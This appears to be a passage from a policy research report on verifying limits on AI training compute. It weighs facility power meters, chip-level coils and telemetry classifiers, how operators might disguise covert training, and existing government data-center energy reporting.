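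Newer chips may widen the bound by supporting shorter number formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) found that a B200 performed 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Changing γ from 2 to 4 in the formula, with everything else as on the A100, would raise the first-stage bound from 1.16 to about 1.56. The energy per operation would also change. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that another chip of the same generation drew about 46 W in a small test with 8-bit numbers and 17 W with 4-bit numbers. Few developers would train a whole frontier model in 4-bit numbers, so the increase matters less to a verifier concerned only with training.

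### Counting hours instead of energy

A verifier could also start from the time the chips were in use. Under one option that Baker and colleagues describe, meters show only whether each server was active, and the verifier compares the active hours with the hours the declared work should have needed:

expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilization)

Utilization, the fraction of a chip's top speed that the work achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. For a declared run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s, a utilization of 50% implies about 560,000 chip-hours and 60% implies about 470,000. If the verifier expects 50%, an operator who can reach 60% has a sixth of the hours free for other work. Expecting 60% would instead make a sixth of an honest operator's hours look suspicious if it managed only 50%.

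Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing their results, so the chip performs more operations than the training requires. These extra operations add to energy readings, but they may not count toward a limit on training. An agreement could restrict the repetition, but Baker and colleagues say a strict restriction would make training substantially less efficient.

The remaining option is to compare a chip's power pattern with the pattern expected from the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this method on a single chip. The method identifies what kind of work ran, but not how much.

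Estimates are much more accurate when nobody is trying to distort them. In a small experiment, the experimenter trained 88 versions of a small language model on two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and counted the operations in each run. An estimator fitted to some of the runs then predicted the operation counts of the others from power readings, with a median error of 12.9%. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the chips made the predictions worse, but a small neural network using all the readings reduced the error to 10.4%.

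The experimenter then changed the training settings to distort the estimates. The median error rose to about 25% under the most effective change, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network had been the most accurate on ordinary runs, but its estimates were the easiest to distort. All the runs used 16-bit numbers, so these errors don't include the effect of changing the number format, which made the most difference on the A100.

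## What do sensors on individual chips add?

A facility meter measures the combined power of thousands of chips, so training on a few of them can go unnoticed. A sensor on one chip measures only that chip, however large the campus is. It also sits between the server's power supply and the chip, so it can record fast changes that the power supply would smooth out. The drawback is that a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one sensor becomes a serious problem with 100,000 of them.

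### A coil around the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The coil picks up the changing magnetic field around the cable, so the operator can change its readings only by changing what the chip does. They recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 open language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 other states, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

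They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a trace through a series of tests on features such as how much of the fluctuation is below a certain frequency. On traces from models that were not in its training data, the classifier correctly identified training, inference or other work 97% of the time. Guessing "training" every time would have been right 55% of the time.

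Training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. Each chip's dip occurs whether or not thousands of chips are waiting for one another, so it might remain detectable even with software like Meta's, which evens out the slow power swings across a cluster. Nobody has published a test of this.

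The probe could sample more slowly. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95%. But the coil can't detect a steady current, so it can't measure total energy, which a verifier needs to calculate the bound on hidden compute.

The 97% figure may not hold elsewhere. In these recordings, inference consisted only of reading prompts, whereas a chatbot also generates answers. Kimpson later built two classifiers from the same traces and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip. One labeled all the prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one of three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference.

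### The chip's own telemetry

Chips already measure their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to detect training. Collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. They made 1,404 recordings on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the B200, on machines with up to eight chips. From 30 seconds of readings, their classifier identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a chip was training. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the readings from other work as training.

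Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% as the classifier's average accuracy on 20 kinds of disguised training it had not seen before. But in the first version of the classifier paper, from 17 June 2026, that figure is the accuracy on the whole collection, most of which was not disguised. The average for unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% including those designed with knowledge of the classifier.

Telemetry is vulnerable because the operator's software reads it, so a dishonest operator could report invented values or replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. A follow-up project by Rahman, described in Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, will instead put external sensors, including a coil, a thermal camera and microphones, on a rig of six consumer chips.

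External measurements can also reveal disguises that the chip's telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a power meter. Excluding the accelerator, the computer drew 68 to 80 W during ordinary computing and 180 to 230 W under four of the disguises, because those disguises kept the main processor busy.

### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise made occasional small changes to a finished model during long stretches of ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect this disguise's brief dip in power raised detection to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that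 disguise, so it may work less well on new ones.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, the 100-day example run would take between 139 and 326 days on the same chips. The hardest disguise to detect also changes only a small part of the model, so it might be good enough for adapting a finished model but would be a poor way to train a new one from scratch.

Rahman and Tajdari got their worst result, 43% detection, against a similar disguise whose designer knew how the classifier worked. They describe this as a disaster scenario, like a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. A forum post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that the normal assumption should be that designers know how the classifier works, because states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting it. This seems right for a treaty, since a government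 is unlikely to accept accusations based on software it cannot examine.

Once trained on examples of a disguise, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected it every time. But a verifier can train a classifier only on disguises it knows about, and it may never discover one that works.

### Checking against declared work

Scher and Thiergart suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's chips so they can record the power patterns of permitted work. The verifier then monitors the chips and flags anything that looks different, so it does not need to anticipate disguises. Kimpson calls this a signature check and tested it with a coil on one H200 and 23.4 hours of recordings.

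The declared activity was processing prompts and generating text with a small language model, plus idle time. Kimpson's program learned only from recordings of this activity, with no examples of training. It repeatedly divides the recordings at random and measures how quickly a new five-second window is separated from the rest. Unusual windows separate quickly and get high scores. The program raises an alarm when three out of five overlapping windows score above a threshold.

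Kimpson then hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted in the test, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In separate recordings, the check also flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference on the same chip, using capacity the inference left unused. An operator might prefer this method because it displaces few customers.

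The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and training between 0.66 and 0.71, so the two ranges overlapped slightly. Undeclared work unrelated to AI scored as high as training, so an alarm shows only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare.

If the operator has declared some training, the recordings have to include it, and the check may then accept secret training of the same kind. When Kimpson added ordinary training to the recordings, the check accepted all of a similar run. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* supports this concern, because its program learned only from the training of Llama models but recognized the training of Qwen models, a different family, as similar. Chip sensors therefore share a weakness with facility meters and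 are most useful at sites that declare only inference.

### When the recordings are wrong

A signature check depends on its recordings of permitted work. If they leave out some of that work, the monitor raises false alarms. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings covered only text generation, and the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time when the chip was idle. The operator would complain about such alarms, and the inspectors would soon find the gap in the recordings.

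A signature check can fail without any sign if its recordings of declared work also include other activity, such as hidden training. The check then accepts that activity as normal, so it raises no alarm during hidden training and no false alarms during declared work that might prompt an investigation.

This can also happen by mistake. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the monitor what was normal and another to set the alarm threshold. When the two sets did not cover the same work, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms.

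The remedy is to run known training on the chip from time to time and see whether the check flags it. A working check flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the check with the mismatched recordings flagged 0.17%. But the known training has to resemble what an operator might hide. In another test, a faulty check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect.

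### False alarms on 100,000 chips

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson's only false alarm came while the chip was idle, so the rate for busy chips could be higher or lower. There were no false alarms in the half hour of declared inference, but with so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip.

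For a site with 100,000 chips to have only one false alarm a year, each chip could average no more than one every 100,000 years. No test could establish a rate that low, so a verifier would have to combine readings from many chips instead of acting on each alarm.

One way is to count how many chips the check flags at the same moment. If it wrongly flags a small fraction q of N chips, and the errors are independent, the count varies by about √(N × q). Using the same 3.6 standard deviations as before, the smallest covert run that the count could reliably reveal is

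L ≈ 3.6 × √(N × q)

Kimpson's check wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows of text generation. At that rate, about 600 of 100,000 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 24. The detection limit would be about 90 chips, far lower than a facility meter's.

That figure is much too optimistic for a real site because the errors would not be independent. If a company released a new model before inspectors had recorded it, every chip running that model might set off an alarm. Conditions can also change from day to day. Kimpson's check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. If 100,000 idle chips all changed in the same way at once, the number flagged would rise from 100 to 9,000 without any covert training.

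Better recordings would remove some of these shared errors. A check based on a few minutes of recorded text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so Kimpson recommends spreading the recordings over several sessions. But Kimpson did not test how the effort grows when a site runs many models and keeps changing them.

### Monitoring a sample

A verifier doesn't need to watch every chip to find a large run. If a covert run uses a share s of the chips and the verifier monitors m chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is part of the run is

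1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

The table applies this to the 600,000-chip campus from the earlier examples. It assumes one false alarm per sensor every 8.8 hours.

| Chips in the covert run | Sensors for a 99% chance of including one | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (10%) | 44 | 120 |
| 6,000 (1%) | 459 | about 1,250 |
| 600 (0.1%) | about 4,600 | about 12,600 |

Even 120 false alarms a day is too many for inspectors to investigate. But Kimpson's false alarm was brief, and the monitor was in alarm for less than 0.1% of the idle time. A chip used for secret training for weeks should set off the alarm repeatedly. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for chips with repeated ones, much as Kimpson and colleagues combine successive readings from a facility meter. If a chip still looked suspicious, the verifier could follow the steps Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous evidence,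 starting with asking the operator for an explanation. The verifier could then sample more chips in the same part of the site.

Sampling works only if the operator can't tell which chips the verifier is watching. With 44 coils in known places, the operator could train on other chips. The forum post suggests making the detection method public while keeping the choice of chips and the measurement times secret. The verifier could, for example, put a coil on every chip and read a random selection.

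The coils themselves would be affordable. Manifund lists one at $150, so 100,000 would cost $15 million, about 0.3% of the roughly $5 billion that 100,000 H100s cost with their servers and networking. That excludes the electronics that read the coils, installation, and protection against tampering. Making the sensors would also take time. Scher and Thiergart estimated that equipping the world's high-performance AI chips could take many months or a couple of years, but they assumed only a few million such chips existed, fewer than manufacturers shipped in 2024.

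### Measuring whole racks

Putting one sensor on each rack instead of one on each chip would reduce the number of sensors at a site with 100,000 chips to 2,500, assuming 40 chips per rack. If each rack sensor raised false alarms as often as Kimpson's chip sensor, the site would have about 280 false alarms an hour instead of 11,000.

The chip-level methods would probably not work on a rack's main supply without major changes. The coils register only fluctuations faster than about 34 times a second, and server power supplies smooth out much of that fast variation. Kimpson and colleagues expect verifiers' meters to sit at the rack or the site's main supply and take about ten readings a second. With such meters, verifiers would have to look for the slower rhythm of chips training together.

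How well that works depends on how the operator arranges the run. If all 40 chips in a rack train in step, their swings add up, as they do across a whole site. If only one chip is training, its signal is no larger than before and has to be detected against the noise of the other 39.

No published test shows whether rack sensors would work. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues also used a single chip and did not try one coil on several chips. They plan to measure many chips training together but do not yet have the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips, all in one machine.

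In those eight-chip tests, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that was spread over several chips, partly because the data passing between them provided extra clues. But Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service answering many users at once, and such services probably make up much of the declared work at a commercial data center.

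## What would per-facility metering require under an international agreement?

A meter on a data center's power supply is less intrusive than sensors on its chips, so states might accept it more readily. Governments have begun to collect electricity figures from individual data centers, mostly for statistics and grid planning. But none of their systems is designed to track how power use rises and falls during training, and the laws governing several of them would keep the figures from a treaty verifier.

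### What governments measure now

EIA, the federal energy-statistics agency, has long surveyed the companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity. EIA (2025) describes ten such surveys, conducted annually, monthly or, in one case, daily. None of them goes to data centers as customers. This helps explain why Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) could not point to any comprehensive statistics on the industry's electricity consumption in their guide for Congress, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*.

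On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed surveying data centers directly, according to a Federal Register notice described in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The new Form EIA-872 would go each year to every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or about 1,400 respondents. EIA expects them to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, just under nine hours each, at a total cost of about $1.16 million. It plans to run the first survey in 2027 and is taking comments until January 26.

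EIA does not specify in the notice whether operators would have to reply. In March, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilots, for which it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA said it planned to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots.

Even a mandatory survey would do little for a treaty verifier, because operators would report their own data and EIA would publish only aggregate figures under a 2018 law on the confidentiality of federal statistics. That law allows EIA to use the answers only for statistics, not for regulation or law enforcement, unless the respondent consents.

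Utilities may soon have to report on computing sites too. A bill that Congress passed on December 1 requires EIA to add these sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales each year, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra. The change is a small part of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) describes as cutting red tape for power and infrastructure projects. Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026) reported on December 3 that the bill was on its way to President Trump for signature.

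The grid operator PJM is also setting up a registry of large customers. It would list new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and record their location, their service area and whether they have their own power supply, as Aton (2026) reported in July in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. PJM also wanted to cut power early in a shortage to those without their own supply. Federal regulators rejected most of the plan on October 9, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

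Regulators seem to have left the registry itself in place. *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reports that PJM will still change how it tracks huge new users, and 商傳媒 reports that regulators approved the 50 MW reporting rule.

Both size thresholds are high for a verifier. A site with 1 MW of computing equipment could hold about 700 H100s. If they ran as efficiently as the chips used to train Grok 4, they would take about a month to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A site just below 50 MW could hold about 29,000 H100s, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

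Ireland's Central Statistics Office adds up readings from data centers' electricity meters, rather than relying on figures from operators, and publishes a total for each quarter. Irish law restricts the underlying records to statistical use. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use and efficiency to a central database every year. It publishes the results in aggregate and keeps each site's figures confidential.

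China's government runs an online monitoring system for the country's largest energy users, generally those that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and can use the readings to enforce rules. For a site that runs on electricity, that threshold is about 81 GWh a year, or an average of 9.3 MW. The system exists to supervise energy saving, and a foreign verifier would have to trust the data Chinese officials provide.

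| System | Sites covered | Readings | Who holds them | Use for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | At least 1 MW of computing equipment | One report a year | EIA | No |
| Form 861 (bill awaiting signature) | Computing sites that utilities serve | One report a year | EIA | Not its purpose |
| PJM registry | New customers of at least 50 MW | None, only site details | PJM | Grid management only |
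| Ireland's metered count | Data centers on the grid | Quarterly totals | Central Statistics Office | No |
| EU database | At least 500 kW of computing equipment | One report a year | European Commission and member states | Efficiency rules only |
| China's online monitoring | Average of about 9 MW or more | Periodic energy totals | Government | Yes, on energy saving |
| Treaty meter | Set by the agreement | At least two a second | Verifier and operator | Yes |

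Producing readings that both the operator and the verifier believed would be much harder than storing them. Two readings a second come to about 63 million a year from each site. At four bytes a reading, 1,400 sites would produce about 1 GB a day, which would be easy to store.

The verifier would also need a declaration from each operator to compare with the meter readings. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require data centers to report their electricity use to the Energy Information Administration, with AI training separated from inference. Operators could lie on such a form, but the verifier could check their answers against the meter.

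### Where the meters would go

Placing a meter closer to the chips leaves fewer other loads that could mask a covert run, but requires the operator to admit more foreign equipment. The table compares three meter positions for a covert run on 12,000 chips at the 600,000-chip campus from the earlier examples. It assumes 4,000 chips per hall and rows of ten racks, with 40 chips per rack.

| Position of the meters | Number needed | Largest share of one reading the run could make up | Smoothing that could still hide it |
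|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One for each connection | 2% | Site batteries, rack equipment, software on the chips |
| Each hall | 150 | 100%, if it fills three halls | Rack equipment, software on the chips |
| Each row | 1,500 | 100%, if it fills 30 rows | Rack equipment, software on the chips |

Hall meters look like the best compromise. Row meters would require ten times as many installations, and an operator could defeat them the same way as hall meters, by spreading the training run evenly over the campus. The run would then make up 2% of every reading at any of the three metering positions.

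The grid connection still needs a meter so the verifier can compare its reading with the sum of the meters inside. Cooling equipment needs its own meters for the same reason.

### Power that the grid does not supply

A meter on the grid connection misses whatever a site generates for itself. Suppose a data center buys 400 MW, then secretly adds 100,000 H100s and 130 MW of gas turbines to power them. Its grid meter still reads 400 MW. To find what the site uses, the verifier has to measure every source:

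P_site = P_grid + P_generated + P_discharge − P_charge − P_export

P_generated is the output of on-site power plants, P_discharge is the power flowing out of batteries, P_charge is the power flowing into them, and P_export is the power the site sends to the grid.

On-site generation is still a small part of the industry's supply. Lawson and colleagues cite the data firm Cleanview's finding that developers intended to use it for 25% of planned data-center capacity. About 2 GW was running by mid-2026, or 2.2% of the announced total, which implies plans for about 90 GW. That 2 GW could power 15 runs of 130 MW. More may follow quickly, since Oil & Gas Watch expects the new bill to make it easier to get permits for gas plants that serve data centers.

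Such a plant can stand on land next to the data center and deliver power over a dedicated line, and some can also sell to the grid. Inspectors would therefore have to trace every cable that enters the site.

Backup generators need meters as well, although they normally run only during outages. Using them for a long covert run would also leave evidence in fuel deliveries. At a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the running example would burn 78 million liters, which would take 26 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters every day. Gas deliveries would be less visible, but at 38% efficiency the run would need about 0.82 TWh of gas, and the pipeline company would have a record of it.

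Batteries can't power a training run for long. One that stores 100 megawatt-hours would power the running example for 46 minutes. Their main use would be to smooth out the training rhythm, which is another reason to meter each hall.

### A meter that both sides can trust

An operator that owns the meter can alter it. The local utility would be a better owner if the suspect were a private company, but a state breaking a treaty could order its utility to falsify the readings, as a city government did in Fuzhou. If the verifier owns the meter, the host state may worry that it contains a listening device.

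Designers of nuclear warhead inspections have a similar problem with their radiation detectors, and one solution they have proposed is random selection. In a data center, the verifier would bring ten identical meters, the host would choose five at random to take apart, and the verifier would install the other five. If two of the ten contained listening devices, the host would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. The verifier could keep ownership of the installed meters and seal them, and each side could receive a copy of the readings.

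Each meter could number its readings and sign them with a secret cryptographic key, so that the verifier would notice if someone altered, repeated or removed any. A signature would prove that a reading came from the meter, but not that all the current passed through the transformers that feed it. An operator could run a cable around the transformers, much as electricity thieves in Malaysia do, so the seals and cameras would have to cover the transformers and their wiring too.

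Comparing the outer meter with the inner ones would expose some of these bypasses. Suppose a 400 MW site has 20 internal feeds of 20 MW, and every meter has the 0.47% error of a good billing meter. If the errors are independent, the sum of the inner readings is uncertain by about 0.4 MW and the outer reading by 1.9 MW. At the same 3.6 standard deviations as before, the verifier could reliably detect an unmetered load of about 7 MW between the outer and inner meters. A separate line that avoided both sets of meters would not affect the comparison, so inspectors would have to find it.

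Calibration matters less for detecting the rhythm than for measuring energy. The rhythm detector uses only relative strengths, so a meter that always reads 1% high gives the same score as an accurate one. In an energy measurement, the same error at a 400 MW site would be 4 MW, enough to power about 3,000 H100s.

In one visit, inspectors could clamp a portable recorder around the supply cables, compare its energy total with the meter's, and then switch a test load on and off once a second to confirm that the meter recorded the swings. The agreement would also need a rule on gaps in the meter's data. A lost hour hardly matters during a 100-day training run, but repeated failures at the same site would justify an inspection.

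### What an inspector would do with an alarm

The 0.1% limit on false alarms in Kimpson and colleagues' test for facility meters applies only if the test never restarts. But without restarts, evidence of compliance accumulates too. At an honest site, the test's running total falls by about 18% in a typical five-minute window, so after a day it would be around 10⁻²⁴. If a covert run began the next morning, the total would have to climb from that level to 1,000 to trigger an alarm.

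The verifier could avoid this by restarting the test every day, at the price of more false alarms:

1,400 sites × 0.001 per day = 1.4 false alarms a day

That is about 510 a year, and a typical site would have one roughly every three years.

Raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would cut the expected number of false alarms from 510 a year to about one every two years. It would only double the evidence needed, because the test multiplies the results from each window together. A run that produced a p-value of 0.01 in every window would set off the alarm after 45 minutes instead of 25. A well-disguised run builds up evidence more slowly, so the higher threshold might let more such runs go undetected before the daily restart.

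These rates hold only if real inference resembles the simulated inference the test is based on. A site with a harmless periodic load, such as a regular batch job, could trigger the alarm every day at either threshold. If 1% of the 1,400 sites had such a load, 14 sites would keep triggering the alarm until someone found the cause.

Without visiting the site, an inspector would first check that the meter was working and that the operator had not already declared training there. The hall meters would show which halls the rhythm in power draw came from, and their energy totals would give a rough upper limit on the size of the workload behind it. The inspector would then ask the operator to explain it.

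If the operator attributes a rhythm in the facility's power draw to an overnight batch of customer requests, the inspector could ask it to pause the batch for a minute. If the rhythm continued, the explanation would be wrong. If it stopped, the operator might have paused a covert run at the same moment, so the next step would be to rerun a sample of the batch on a computer both sides trust and check whether it produced the same rhythm. The last step would be a visit with chip-level probes.

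This order keeps the work manageable. If each of the 510 alarms took half a day to resolve at a desk, the verifier would need little more than one full-time inspector. If every alarm led to a two-day visit by three people, it would need about 14 inspectors.

### Tracking chips or metering power

Researchers disagree about how much verification should rely on electricity data. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centers. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and inspectors can count them and follow each one from the factory, whereas electricity can't be tracked item by item. Baker and colleagues also account for chips, but they want several independent layers of verification so that inspectors can still detect a violation if one layer fails.

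Power sensing is useful because it doesn't require trusting the operator's hardware. An operator may have altered the electronics or software that a chip uses to report its location or workload, but the operator can change the reading of an intact external meter only by changing the computation or smoothing the power draw.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the violation is specified. Chip tracking is better suited to finding secret stocks of chips than to finding diversion, which moves no chips. If tracking and metering each missed a violation one time in five, and their failures were independent, both would miss it one time in 25. But tracking would miss diversion every time, so the two together would still miss it one time in five.

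The layers of verification may also fail together, because a government able to falsify its utility's records could probably falsify its chip inventory too. The layers are independent only if they use different equipment controlled by different parties. This is a reason for the verifier to own the meters even where a good utility meter is already in place.

If an agreement could start with only metering or chip tracking, chip tracking should probably come first. Without an inventory of chips, an operator could move them to an unmetered building. Tracking would also let the verifier see where meters are needed.

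### Secrecy, cost and access

Companies have good reason to keep their power records secret, because a competitor who saw two readings a second could work out when a company was training, for how long, and on roughly how many chips.

The meter could protect much of this by analyzing the readings itself. Five minutes of data at two readings a second is 600 numbers, which the rhythm detector reduces to one score. The meter could send out only that score and store the readings on site, encrypted so that opening them requires a key from each side. The agreement would then have to treat refusing to supply a key as a violation, since otherwise a guilty operator would always refuse. Keeping the readings would also let the verifier test old records later with better software.

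Metering looks cheap compared with the chips. If a sealed and tested meter cost $100,000 to install, metering all 150 halls of the 600,000-chip campus would cost $15 million. At the earlier price of about $50,000 per H100, the chips in those halls would have cost $30 billion, or 2,000 times as much. A hall of 4,000 H100s loses about $110,000 of its value per day over a five-year life, so shutting it down for a day to fit a meter would roughly double the cost of metering it. Sensors that clamp around a cable avoid most of this downtime, and builders of new halls could install meters before the chips arrive.

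The hardest objection to answer is that states may refuse access to inspectors. A state that kept foreign inspectors out of its data halls might still accept a meter at the substation outside the fence, but that meter would miss on-site generation and any fluctuations in power draw that a battery had smoothed. In return, the state could, for example, ban smoothing equipment at sites declared for inference only, though its utilities may require that equipment to protect the grid.

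Military and intelligence data centers would be even harder to monitor, because governments would probably exempt them from metering. Moving chips into an exempt site would leave a gap in a chip inventory, but operators could switch chips already there to covert training without changing anything verifiers were allowed to measure.
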